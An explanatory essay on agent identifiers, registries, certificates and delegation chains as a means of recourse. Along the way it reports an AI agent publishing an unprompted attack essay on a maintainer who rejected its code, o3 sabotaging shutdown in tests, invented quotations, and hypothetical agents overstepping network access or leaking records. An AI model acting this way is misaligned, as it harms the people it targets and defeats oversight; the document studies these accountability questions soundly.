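# Traceable identifiers for AI agents: registries, certificates and recourse without surveillance

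## Agents that cannot be traced, and the argument for registering them

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions, such as making purchases or sending messages, with limited human direction. Agents act through ordinary internet services, and the people they deal with often have no way to learn who deployed them. Researchers and companies have proposed registration as a remedy. Each agent would carry an identifier, which is a unique string, and a registry would record the person or organisation responsible for it. Anyone could check that the identifier was genuine and current. The registry would keep the name private until someone with a lawful claim asked for it. Car licence plates work in roughly this way, in that a bystander can note the plate and an authority can use it to look up a name.

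### The matplotlib case

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Maintainers decide which outside code to accept, and matplotlib accepts new code only when a human who understands the changes vouches for it. In February 2026, an account named crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib on the code-sharing site GitHub. The account belonged to an AI agent named MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw. That software, released about two weeks earlier, lets people give an agent a personality in a text file and leave it running on their own computer.

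Shambaugh closed the request. The agent then researched him and published an essay of about 1,100 words accusing him of bias and gatekeeping. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) described an agent "of unknown ownership". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* dates the attack to 11 February and lists the deployer as unknown. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had read its essay but not his reply.

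With a reader's help, Shambaugh assembled the account's public activity log. It showed the agent working for 59 hours without a break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came eight hours in. He took the unbroken activity as good evidence that a program was acting on its own. The log contained no name, so he publicly asked the owner to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred.

The agent's operator came forward six days after the attack but stayed anonymous. The operator said that the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine and had been a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. The operator's instructions were mostly a few words long ("you respond, dont ask me"), and the operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote it without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the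 operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. These are his own estimates, and they rest partly on a statement that nobody can verify. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and by the time of his last post the account was no longer active. The harm therefore stopped while the operator was still anonymous, but compensation or a court judgment would have required a name.

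In the same week, the technology news site Ars Technica ran a story about the attack with quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. The site retracted the story, the reporter apologised and took responsibility, and more than 1,300 commenters knew whom to blame. Shambaugh contrasted this with the attack, arguing that reputation keeps people honest only when it can attach to an identity.

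The case shows only what a capable victim could learn without legal powers. His three follow-up posts mention no lawsuit and no court order for GitHub's records, so it is unclear what a judge could have made GitHub disclose.

### Where the existing traces stop

GitHub had more information about crabby-rathbun than Shambaugh could see, and most services that agents use likewise hold more about an agent than the people it deals with can see. But each kind of trace can fail to lead to a person.

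An IP address is the number that tells the internet where to send traffic. An internet provider can match an address and a time to a subscriber, and providers share such records with criminal investigators. But addresses change, and several users can share one. For these reasons, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) warn in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that an address may not reliably identify an agent instance, meaning one running copy of an agent with its own user, memory, tools and history. If the agent runs on a rented server, the address leads first to the hosting company.

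A login ties actions to an account, but how reliably the account identifies a person depends on the service's checks. Banks must verify who their customers are, while GitHub opens an account for anyone with a working email address. "crabby-rathbun" was a pseudonym, an identifier that does not itself reveal the person behind it. The operator had also given the agent its own accounts to avoid leaking personal data, which is reasonable security practice but removed the most obvious link to a human.

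An API key is a secret string that a program sends to an online service to show which customer is calling. The key may well be linked to payment details, but only the service that issued it can look them up, and the key does not identify the customer to any other service. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) object in *IDs for AI Systems* that such credentials identify a user or a device at one service and cannot show that the same agent acted at two. According to the 2025 paper, they also cannot connect a sub-agent to the agent that created it. Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent did. An open model running on a home computer needs no provider's key.

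A domain name may be more useful for tracing an agent, since somebody has to register it, but the registrant may not be the agent's operator. The address that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) gave for the attack was a subdomain of github.io, a domain that GitHub owns and lets its users publish pages on, so the registration pointed to GitHub. An operator who buys a domain leaves a customer record with the seller, but the seller may never have checked it and may not show it to strangers.

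Agents can give names for themselves, but any program can send the same name. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an imagined case in which a swarm of agents sets out to speed up a household's internet connection and ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. The log shows an entity calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", which nobody claims.

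Arbel and his co-authors also point out that everyone who makes or uses agents, honest or not, has some reason to prefer that the agents' actions be hard to trace, because they risk liability for those actions. Hiding is also easy, because starting another copy of a model takes far less effort than stealing a human identity or setting up a shell company.

It may still be possible to trace an agent that has no identifier. In their example of agents that place scam calls, Chan and colleagues concede that police could often trace the caller through telephone records and internet providers, and that identifiers might only save them time. Tracing the caller is harder for a victim whose loss is small and whose case the police don't pursue.

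### One agent signs one message

When Shambaugh asked the agent's operator to come forward, he guarded against impostors by telling claimants to send him a unique code and then post the same code from one of the agent's accounts. Only someone who controlled the account could do both, so the test established control without requiring a name. Digital signatures do the same mathematically, and nearly every registration proposal builds on them.

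Suppose a small travel firm runs an agent that books rooms, and the agent sends a hotel the message "Two rooms, 3 March, at most 300 euros." The firm's software has already generated a key pair, made up of a secret key that stays with the agent and a public key that anyone may have. To sign the message, the software first converts it to a fixed-length number, called a hash, which changes if even one character of the message changes. It then combines the hash with the secret key to produce a second number, the signature, and sends it with the message. The hotel's software uses the public key to check whether the signature matches the message.

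For a small example, suppose that in RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, the public key is (33, 3), the secret key is 7 and the hash is 4.

- The agent's software computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. That is the signature.
- The hotel's software computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which matches the hash of the message it received.

If someone had changed 300 euros to 3,000 on the way, the hash would have been different and the check would have failed. Anyone can work out the secret key when the number is as small as 33, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 times 11. Real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which nobody knows how to factor in a practical amount of time with ordinary computers.

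A valid signature lets the hotel confirm that the message is intact and came from a holder of the secret key, but not who that holder is. Anyone can generate a new key pair in a moment, and then a thousand more. The IETF's *AID-1* (2026), a draft standard from September, likewise states that a public key or an API credential does not by itself establish a trusted identity for an agent.

A certificate fills part of that gap. A certificate authority, an organisation that others trust to make such checks, examines the travel firm's papers and signs a short statement that this public key belongs to the agent with identifier T-4821. The hotel's software already holds the authority's public key, or can reach it through a chain of other certificates, so it can check this second signature the way it checked the first. The hotel doesn't need to have dealt with the firm before. The certificate can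 leave out the firm's name and state only that the authority knows who the firm is.

The registry publishes T-4821's public key and whether its registration is current. It keeps the owner record, which names the travel firm, private. If the agent books thirty rooms and pays for none, the hotel can take the signed message and identifier to the registry or a court. If a thief copies the secret key, signatures made with it will still pass the mathematical check. The registry therefore has to revoke, or cancel, the registration, and the hotel has to confirm that the registration is current before relying on the identifier.

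An identifier needs a signature because anyone can copy the identifier itself. Chan and colleagues list three attacks on an ID system: altering an ID in transit, forging one in someone else's name, and attaching a genuine one to a different agent. In the hotel's case, the authority's signature exposes an altered or forged certificate. The agent's own signature on each message protects against another agent using its certificate, as long as the secret key stays secret. An eavesdropper could still resend an old signed booking, so practical systems also include a time or a one-off number in the message.

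### Where the proposal came from

The 2024 paper by Chan and nine co-authors drew on the examples of aircraft tail numbers, product serial numbers and the certificates behind secure websites. It defined an ID as a container for an identifier and a set of attributes, which might include the agent's safety documentation, its past incidents, or the IDs of the agents that created it. Each ID would belong to a single instance, because two copies of the same model can have different users and behave differently.

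Naming the owner was a minor part of that design. The paper suggested that a user identifier might suit only high-stakes settings, such as an agent that works with critical infrastructure, and left it out of the attributes proposed for a first version. It recommended limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and said services should still admit agents without them.

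The focus shifted to ownership in 2025, when Chan and colleagues treated identity binding as infrastructure in its own right. Identity binding means checking who a legal person is and linking that identity to an agent or its actions. They stressed that the identity can be linked without being published, and suggested that a trusted intermediary could hold it. After the attack on him, Shambaugh called for "ownership traceability" and for platforms to enforce it.

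By the summer of 2026, companies had begun to build identity systems for AI agents. Constantin (2026) reported in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* that there was still no shared way to prove who owns an agent or answers for it. Cerf, who co-designed the protocols that carry internet traffic, had just joined the advisory council of a group that belongs to Identity Digital, a firm that runs domain registries. The group's DNSid design would tie each agent's identity to an existing domain name.

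### The argument in five premises

The case for registration, in the form that promises both recourse and privacy, rests on these claims:

1. **A remedy needs a definite legal person.** Courts order people and companies to pay, retract or stop. Agents are not legal entities. Arbel and colleagues give the name "thin identity" to the link between an agent's act and a human, and regard it as the necessary first step wherever a human should be liable. They also want the law to act on agents directly, through a new kind of company that AIs would run and humans would own.
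2. **Existing traces often do not lead to one.** Addresses, accounts, keys and domains may end at a pseudonym or an intermediary, or at a record that the harmed party cannot obtain.
3. **A registered identifier would.** This supposes that somebody has checked the responsible party, that the record is up to date, and that the harmful act carries evidence connecting it to the identifier.
4. **A registry can keep the owner's name from people with no lawful claim to it.** Those people include curious strangers, competitors, and officials acting outside their powers.
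5. **Enough agents would carry genuine identifiers.** "Enough" depends on the purpose. A bank that turns away unregistered agents needs only its own customers to take part, while the target of an anonymous attack needs the attacker's agent to be on the register.

If all five hold, someone attacked as Shambaugh was could take the essay's identifier to the registry, show a lawful claim and learn the operator's name, while a reader who merely disliked the essay could not. Without confidentiality, that reader could also find out who runs the agent. An operator like Rathbun's would be missing from the register if participation were too narrow.

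## What an agent identifier identifies

The travel firm's identifier, T-4821, could refer to several things. The firm's booking agent runs on a language model that an AI company trained. A software vendor built a booking product around that model and sold it to thousands of firms. The travel firm may have three copies of the agent running at once, and one may have started a helper to compare room prices. A hotel trying to recover its money and a vendor looking for a bug need identifiers for different parts of this arrangement.

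### Six candidates

The broadest thing an agent identifier could identify is the model, the trained system that produces the agent's text and decisions. A hotel can use the model's name to learn roughly how capable the agent is and whether the model has known weaknesses. That may help with a claim against the developer if, say, a defect makes the model misread prices. But millions of people may use the same model, so its name does not identify the person using a particular agent.

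The software product is the model together with the vendor's instructions, tools and interface. Its name identifies the vendor, which helps establish whether the vendor's design caused the harm, for example by letting agents confirm bookings without a spending limit. The name doesn't distinguish the travel firm from the vendor's other customers.

An agent instance, or one running copy, is narrower. Chan and colleagues' 2025 definition includes the underlying model as well as the copy's memory and tools. They compare an instance to a running program, which the operating system labels with a number called a process ID. If someone opens the same program twice, the computer runs two processes with separate IDs and can stop one without affecting the other. Chan and colleagues want to be able to act against a harmful agent just as selectively. The comparison is imperfect because an operating system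 controls every process on its computer, but nobody controls every agent on the internet. An instance is also distinct from the hardware it runs on. A provider may process requests from several instances together on one chip, so finding the machine does not isolate the agent. With an instance identifier, the hotel can say which copy booked the rooms, and a court can ask what instructions and information that copy had.

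A sub-agent is an instance that another agent started to do part of a task. Its identifier is most useful if it also shows which agent started it and what authority that agent gave it. That information helps a court decide whether the sub-agent exceeded its authority or the parent agent gave it too much.

A deployment is an agent as one party has set it up and put it to work, with its own instructions, accounts and permissions. It may run as one instance today and fifty tomorrow, so all copies of the travel firm's booking agent are one deployment. *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, similarly treats an agent as a workload, meaning software running to do a job, that needs an identifier and credentials. The hotel can learn from a deployment's identifier that it is dealing with the same operation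 as last month. The identifier can also lead a harmed person to the party they usually want to reach, the one that chose the agent's settings and could have supervised it.

An identifier can also belong to a person and cover whatever software acts for them. Estonia's agent code, for instance, names a person's machine identity rather than the agent. A hotel can then tell whether two requests were made for the same person, and a court can tell whom to summon, but neither learns which program acted.

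### Software or instance in OAuth

Engineers already face a version of this choice in OAuth, the standard that lets people give an app access to, say, their calendar without sharing a password. The app identifies itself to the calendar service with a client ID. As Parecki (2026) explains in *Solving the Missing Trust Anchor in Dynamic Client Registration with CIMD*, OAuth's original design relied on developers signing up with each service in advance and receiving an ID for the app. This gave the service a record of who was responsible for the app. The ID identified the software, and every installed copy used the same one.

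Advance registration becomes impractical when thousands of apps may connect to thousands of services, so a later extension lets an app register itself when it connects. Each copy of the app can then get its own client ID, which comes closer to identifying an instance. But the service can't reliably tell who developed the app, since anyone can register under any name. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026) proposes using a web address as the client ID, so that the service can look up the app's details there. The ID would then identify the software again rather than a single copy.

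This ambiguity came up in November 2026 at the IETF 127 meeting in San Francisco, where the OAuth working group held a joint session with WIMSE, a group that works on identities for running software. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the session discussed the assumptions behind client IDs. Flanagan, a consultant on identity standards, adds that the field has not been precise about whether an ID names a piece of software or one instance of it.

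Flanagan gives the example of an agent that creates a sub-agent, and asks what a service dealing with the sub-agent needs to know. The service may not need an identity. It can check that an agent has permission for an action without learning who gave the permission, and the software's name is little help in deciding whether to allow a request. Flanagan describes a discussion but reports no decision. Flanagan's earlier article, *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026), warns readers not to mistake the group's discussion of a proposal for its acceptance as a standard.

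McGuinness's *Client Instances Are Actors Not New Clients* uses an invented data breach to argue for naming each running copy of an agent. An agent called planner-agent sends 80,000 customer records to an outside address. It has a valid OAuth token (a digital pass), and an employee named Alice has approved its access. The log contains Alice's name and planner-agent's client ID. But the vendor runs thousands of copies of planner-agent, and the log doesn't show which copy made the request or whether another agent started it. To stop that one copy, the vendor may have to shut down the product for every customer.

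Giving each instance of an agent its own client ID would overload the register. By McGuinness's rough estimate, 1,000 agents that each start five short-lived sub-agents a day would generate about 1.8 million registrations a year. McGuinness instead proposes keeping one client ID per product and adding two names to the token, one for the instance and one for the instance that started it. The product's owner would choose an issuer to vouch for these names. A security team could then cancel one sub-agent without stopping the others. The cancelled sub-agent might still be able to use its existing tokens until they expired. An attacker who took over the issuer could also obtain false names.

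A further draft, McGuinness's *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (2026), would also put the platform, model and runtime environment in the token, so a single token would identify several of the candidates at once. The draft's July text counts "a specific agent session, task execution, or runtime" as an instance, which is loose enough that one platform could issue a new identifier for every ten-minute task while another kept the same one for months. Both proposals are individual drafts, not IETF standards.

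### The argument for counting agents by their goals

Thin identity only traces an AI agent to a human. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law also needs "thick identity" to deter agents directly. Thick identity is a way to divide AI systems into separate agents, each with stable and coherent goals.

1. Human liability alone will leave too many harms undeterred. Owners may be abroad or unable to pay, and even a careful owner can't check every decision an agent makes.
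2. Capable agents pursue goals of their own and change course when an action becomes more costly. Penalties can therefore influence them, whether or not they are conscious.
3. A penalty deters only if it falls on the entity whose goals led to the act.
4. Models, instances and conversations do not reliably correspond to separate sets of goals.
5. The law therefore needs a unit whose boundaries follow goals.

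They support the third premise with a story about identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will not restrain Betty. But if both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's misdeeds and may transfer her own assets to Betty so that no court can seize them. To deter the twins, a court should punish Betty alone if she cares only about herself, and both twins if they work as a team.

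Copies of a model may share a goal or work against each other. Suppose one copy is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. Both might be satisfied if the user gets some flight, or each might try to defeat the other's booking. Nobody can tell which just from knowing that they run the same model. Agents built on different companies' models may also share a goal, and researchers cannot reliably read goals from a model's internal workings. Arbel and colleagues propose AI-run companies, which they expect to solve this problem because AIs in control of a company's money would share that control only with AIs whose goals matched theirs.

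The first premise understates what human liability can do. The law can make owners pay for harm even when they took reasonable care, as it does for some dangerous activities. Owners then have a reason to choose safer agents, or use fewer of them, even though they can't watch every decision. This doesn't help victims when the owner has no money, but making the agent liable wouldn't help them either unless it had assets.

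Critics have also questioned whether agents are independent enough for the second premise to hold. Arbel and colleagues cite the legal scholar Maarten Herbosch, who argued in 2025 that agents were too limited and too reliant on human consultation for legal personhood to be appealing. They reply that this already seems dated because agents now complete long tasks by themselves. That answers the doubt about capability well, but an agent that can finish a long task won't necessarily weigh a fine against its goal. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation to show that language models respond to changing legal incentives, but a model's choices in a simulation are only weak evidence of how an agent would act with real assets at risk.

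It is also unclear whether an agent's goals have stable boundaries. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt said that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care what happens to their copies, but the models could equally have been reacting to the wording. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) describes research by Douglas and colleagues in which framing an AI's identity differently changed its behaviour. If an operator can move an agent's boundaries by editing a prompt, those boundaries are a poor basis for a lasting identifier.

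For recourse, the match between penalties and goals matters much less. A hotel left with thirty unpaid rooms needs someone who can pay, whether or not the booking agent's three copies had the same goal. Arbel and colleagues' own technical design reflects this. An agent that starts seventeen copies gives each one a token with its own limits, so one copy may inspect network settings but not change them, and another may spend up to $100. A bank checks the token and "need not know or care" whether two copies are the same agent. The hotel can recover its money without thick identity, though thick identity may still help deter agents.

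### Five hard cases

Suppose that T-4821 names the travel firm's deployment. The booking agent starts 200 sub-agents, which contact hotels for ten minutes and then shut down. One of them makes a booking under a false name. The model and product names would be the same for all 200 sub-agents and for other customers' agents. If every sub-agent had to register separately, the registry would handle 200 registrations and 200 cancellations, and by the time the hotel complained, the relevant entry would describe a sub-agent that no longer existed. With a deployment identifier, the hotel can complain about T-4821. The firm can find the sub-agent responsible if each one signed under its own name, such as T-4821/137, and the firm kept the records. The owner's personal machine identity would also lead to the right party, but it would not distinguish the 200 sub-agents from everything else that acts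 for that person.

The firm then copies the agent, including its memory, to a second server. Both copies have the same history at that moment, so with instance identifiers somebody has to decide which one keeps the old name. A simple rule could give the new copy a new key and a new name, with a note of where it came from. With a deployment identifier, the copying hardly matters while the same firm runs both copies. But if a departing employee takes a copy home, the employee is a different operator, so T-4821 should not cover the stolen copy, even though its model, product and memory are identical. If the employee also took the secret key, the registry has to revoke it.

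If the vendor replaces the underlying model, the agent keeps the same instructions, accounts and memory but may make different mistakes. Read literally, Chan and colleagues' definition makes it a new instance, because the model is part of what defines one. Philosophers disagree about a similar case, in which a system switches between models during a conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) recounts David Chalmers's proposal to treat the whole conversation as one continuing individual, which he called a thread, but favours counting a separate individual for each model. A registry doesn't have to settle the dispute. The travel firm is still answerable for the agent, so T-4821 should stay the same. But the agent's good record is now weaker evidence of how it will behave, and anyone investigating a fault needs to know which model was running, so the registry entry should give the model version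 and the date of each change.

Suppose the travel firm's booking agent and refund agent share one secret key. Either agent can sign as the other, so a valid signature doesn't show which one made it, and an identifier for each instance fails. The hotel can still hold the firm to the booking, but the firm can't revoke one agent's key without stopping the other agent. If two different firms share the key, each can blame the other. Arbel and colleagues mention a Brazilian paternity case in which a DNA test could not show which of two identical twins was the father, and neither twin admitted it. The court ordered both to pay child support. Courts could treat firms that share a key the same way, which would give the firms a good reason to stop sharing it.

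Finally, the firm sells the agent to a competitor on 1 June, along with its memory and customer accounts. In July, a hotel complains about a booking from May. If the registry has replaced the old owner's name with the new one, the hotel will pursue the wrong company. The names of the model and the product don't change with the sale, so they don't show who owned the agent in May. A personal machine identity stays with the seller, but the hotel would need to know that this identity was in use in May.

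One way to handle the sale is to retire the identifier. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, Campbell et al., 2026), an exploratory draft, proposes giving each workload an identifier that is never reassigned. The draft is about how agents get access to other companies' services, but a registry could apply the same rule by ending T-4821 on the day of the sale and making the buyer register the agent again. An owner might then escape a bad record by selling the agent to a friendly company, so the new entry should link to the old one. Alternatively, the registry could keep T-4821 and record the date of each change of owner. For AI-run companies, Arbel and colleagues want a change of ownership to take effect only once it is on a public record, as with land. A registry that keeps owners' names private would have to enter the sale in the owner record instead.

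### Matching the unit to the purpose

The deployment is the most suitable unit for a registry meant to provide recourse. It usually lasts long enough for someone to complain about it, and it can be traced to the party running the agent at the time, provided the registry dates its entries and separate owners use separate keys. Other purposes need other units, and most of the information about those units can stay outside the central registry.

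| Purpose | What to identify | Where to keep the information |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain payment or a court order | The deployment and its responsible party | Registry, with the party's name in the owner record |
| Stop one faulty copy | The instance | The operator's or platform's own systems |
| Work out how a task went wrong | The sub-agent and the agent that started it | Signed logs |
| Warn others about a defect | The model and product versions | Public registry entry |
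| Check that software acts for a particular person | The person's machine identity | Only the services that need it |
| Deter the agent itself | AI systems that share goals | No reliable method yet |

The owner still partly decides where one deployment ends and another begins. The travel firm could register its booking and refund agents together or separately, and either might be reasonable. But the registry would need a rule to stop the firm from registering the same agent as a new deployment after every complaint.

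## Binding an identifier to a responsible person or organisation

The unpaid hotel can use T-4821 to seek recourse through the registry only if someone has already established that the travel firm exists and that T-4821 is its agent. These two steps, authentication and linking, make up identity binding as Chan and colleagues describe it.

To authenticate the travel firm, a registry might look it up in the national company register and confirm that the person filling in the form is allowed to act for it. For a private individual, the registry might examine a passport or rely on a bank that has already done so. Some proposals would require much less. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), which describes a way for people to hand limited authority to agents, would allow a link to an email account, a stronger digital identity or an account inside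 a company.

To link the firm to its agent, the registry can send the agent a random number to sign. If the signature is valid, the registry enters the agent's public key beside the firm's name in the owner record. A particular booking must also carry the agent's signature to be linked to the firm. Chan and colleagues warn that people can strip identity data from a file and may be able to remove a watermark, so a reposted essay can easily lose its link to the agent that wrote it. They also doubt that anyone could link every mouse click to an agent, and ask whether linking groups of actions would work better. For the hotel, the natural group is a completed booking.

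A registry can correctly verify a person's identity from a genuine passport and still attach that person's name to a key that somebody else controls.

### What a name leaves open

A service can recognise a program or a key without knowing who owns it, so authenticating software does not bind it to a responsible person or organisation. Authorisation, which covers what an agent may do, is also separate from binding. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal records the right doctor, but it treats the agent as if it had a doctor's full abilities and opens the patient's whole file, including a video assessment. The agent can read only text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. The login identifies who is answerable, but it contains no information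 about the agent's limits.

A name does not settle legal responsibility either. Chan and colleagues note that the employee who uses an agent, the manager who reviews its actions and the company that employs them could each bear some of it. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a company may have to answer for an act that a reasonable outsider would think it had authorised, even if it had not. South and colleagues discuss Air Canada, which argued that it was not liable for what its website chatbot had told a customer. The airline lost, but nobody had needed a registry to identify it. According to Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, an Australian parliamentary committee recommended in November 2026 that the law be able to hold people and companies accountable for tasks that agents carry out in their place.

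### Developer, host, deploying company or user

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a woman who asks her agent to book a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. Any of the three agents may have made the mistake, so each needs a responsible party of its own.

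Several parties could be held responsible for her agent. The developer of the underlying model is easy to find and can probably pay, but it didn't choose the flight. If every agent were traced to its model's developer, a few companies would receive complaints about millions of users and would need detailed records of what those users did. The host, which runs the software, can stop the agent quickly and usually has a paying customer on file, but an agent running on its operator's own computer has no separate host. The company that deploys the agent chooses its tools and spending limits, and the user sets the task.

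Chan and colleagues allow for naming several parties, including overseers and insurers that agree to take on some of the responsibility. This could help a court, but it would not help a hotel much if the parties all blamed one another. A registry could instead require one responsible party, normally whoever deployed the agent, and list any others by role. For the booking agent, the responsible party would be the travel firm rather than the employee who switched it on, who may have left since and probably can't pay for thirty rooms. When someone sets up an agent at home, the deployer and the user are the same person.

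Choosing the responsible party is harder when a consumer uses a ready-made agent from a large AI company, because she gave the instruction but the company decided almost everything else about the agent. South and colleagues suggest that AI companies could vouch for their users when agents visit other services. A registry could then list the AI company as the responsible party, and the company would record which customer gave which instruction. The hotel would have a solvent company to approach, but there would be another private file on what customers do.

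### A purchase under a $500 limit

Suppose the travel firm needs a printer. It has authorised an employee, Maya, to buy equipment, and she gives the job to a purchasing agent. The agent starts a sub-agent to deal with one shop. Each of them has a key pair, and they produce four signed statements:

1. The firm states that the holder of Maya's key may order office equipment for up to $2,000 an order until 31 December.
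2. On Monday, Maya states that the agent may spend up to $500 in total on a printer until Friday at 18:00, and may pass on part of this authority.
3. On Tuesday, the agent states that the sub-agent may spend up to $200 at the shop until Thursday at 18:00.
4. On Wednesday, the sub-agent orders a printer for $180, under order number 7731.

The sub-agent sends all four statements to the shop. Each statement names the key that must sign the next one, so the shop can follow them from the firm to the order.

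| Link | What the shop checks | How the link can break |
|---|---|---|
| Firm to Maya | The key belongs to a real company, and Maya's authority is current | The shop doesn't trust whoever vouched for the firm, or Maya has left and nobody cancelled her authority |
| Maya to agent | Maya's key signed the permission, and Friday's deadline hasn't passed | The agent simply logs in as Maya, so there is no separate permission |
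| Agent to sub-agent | Maya allowed the agent to delegate, and the new limits are no wider than hers | The agent hands over an API key instead of a signed statement |
| Sub-agent to order | The item, shop, price and date are within the limits, and the order number is new | Somebody resends an old order or takes control of the sub-agent |

The sub-agent can spend only $200, the lowest of the limits in the chain ($2,000, $500 and $200). The earliest deadline also applies. If the agent had written $800 into the sub-agent's permission, the shop should have rejected it, because the agent had only $500 to pass on. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a widely used sign-in standard, would require systems to check the whole chain and ensure that no step grants more than the one before it.

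Narrowing each permission doesn't limit total spending, though. The agent could start five sub-agents, give each a valid $200 permission and send them to five shops. Every shop would see a valid chain, and the firm could end up spending $1,000. Somebody who sees all the orders has to keep a running total, and the bank or card company is well placed to do it. South and colleagues make the related recommendation that an agent buy through services that store the card securely and enforce a spending limit, rather than carry the card number with an instruction to stay within budget.

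Their own design mainly concerns Maya's link. It builds on OpenID Connect, the sign-in standard that OIDC-A would extend. One token describes Maya and another describes her agent. Maya then signs a delegation token that refers to both, for instance by their hashes, and sets the limits and expiry time. If someone attaches her permission to a different agent, the hashes no longer match. Under a draft on delegation receipts submitted to the IETF, only the user's private key could sign the permission, and the signed record would go into an append-only log before the agent starts. This would make it hard for the company running the agent to invent a permission afterwards.

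Maya would probably rather write "get a decent printer, nothing extravagant", an instruction the shop can't check. South and colleagues propose having a language model turn such instructions into precise rules, which Maya would approve and ordinary software would enforce. Maya's approval is the weak point because, as they acknowledge, people may miss a subtle mistake in the translation, and people who see too many prompts start to approve them without reading.

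### Why such chains are rare

Many agents act as their users. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, describes agents that operate a browser without outside services being able to detect them. If such an agent bought a printer for Maya, the shop's log would list Maya as the buyer. The paper calls this impersonation and recommends tokens that name both the user and the agent.

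The survey *AI Identity* (April 2026) traces the problem to OAuth, which assumes that a person is present to give consent and that authority passes in one step from an app to a service. An agent may act hours after the person consents and call several services in a row. Developers who use OAuth unchanged tend to let the agent reuse the person's token or give it a long-lived key with broad access. Either practice makes it harder to tell who did what.

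Chains are also harder to check when they cross between organisations. The shop may have no agreement with the travel firm and no reason to trust the system that issued Maya's authority. The IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft from August, notes that even when tokens record several steps, often only the issuer's own policy stops a later step from exceeding the authority of an earlier one, so the shop has to trust the issuer. Some steps may not use OAuth. The engineer Kieran Sweeney asked the organisers of a proposed IETF group for guidance on chains that include cookies, API keys or custom session tokens.

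That proposed group is AUDIT. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) argued that existing logs and authorisation systems each capture part of what happened, but offer no shared way to connect a user's intention to an agent's actions at other organisations. The IETF declined Kühlewind's request for a session on 6 July, but AUDIT got a "birds of a feather" session at IETF 127 in November. The IETF uses these sessions to explore a topic before deciding whether to set up a working group. The agenda excluded presentations of draft solutions and gave half an hour to open discussion of the group's scope and charter.

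Under Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture, the user, the agent and the outside service each record their own part, and a shared tracking number links the records. In one sample record, an agent gives a sub-agent permission at 10:01 to send email until 10:30. A separate body would normally store the records, because an agent's own log is weak evidence for outsiders. If the firm and the shop disagreed about the printer, an auditor could compare the shop's record of the order with the agent's.

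The design can't help if the shop refuses to keep records or if everyone involved colludes. The tracking number could also let services link one person's activities, so Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the chain with an opaque identifier when it leaves an organisation.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a project on agent identity at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. *AI Identity* reports that the project has flagged the lack of a standard format for delegation chains. Without one, the printer shop may need different software to read each customer's chain.

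### The verifiable Legal Entity Identifier

The printer shop's trust in the whole chain depends on the travel firm's key. A Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that banks and regulators use to tell organisations apart. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the system and publishes the legal name and address behind each code. Like any identifier on its own, the code does not prove that the firm sent a message.

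The verifiable LEI, or vLEI, adds digital signatures. GLEIF signs a credential for an approved issuer. The issuer checks the firm's representatives and signs a credential that ties the firm's LEI to a key the firm controls. Further credentials can name people who act for the firm in a role, such as Maya as a buyer. The shop can follow the signatures from Maya's credential back to GLEIF.

McConvey (2026), in *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent*, reported in September on a GLEIF paper that applies the idea to payments by agents and describes verifiable organisational identity as critical to them. In the printer purchase, the vLEI would be most useful for verifying the link from the firm to Maya. Maya would still have to supply the $500 limit and Friday deadline.

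The vLEI suits companies better than hobbyists, because someone who runs an agent at home for fun would normally have no LEI. It also reveals the firm's name to the shop, so a registry that promised confidentiality would have to check the vLEI itself and give the shop only proof that the agent was registered. An LEI shows that a company exists, but a shell company with no money can get one.

### Hardware in place of a responsible human

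*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a registry in which an agent needs no responsible human. The registry would tie the agent's identity to a physical device, such as a security chip in a computer or a USB security key. The manufacturer puts a secret key into the device and certifies it, and the design relies on nobody being able to copy that key out. Each device can support at most one identity within a registry's namespace, so a hundred hardware-backed identities there would require a hundred devices.

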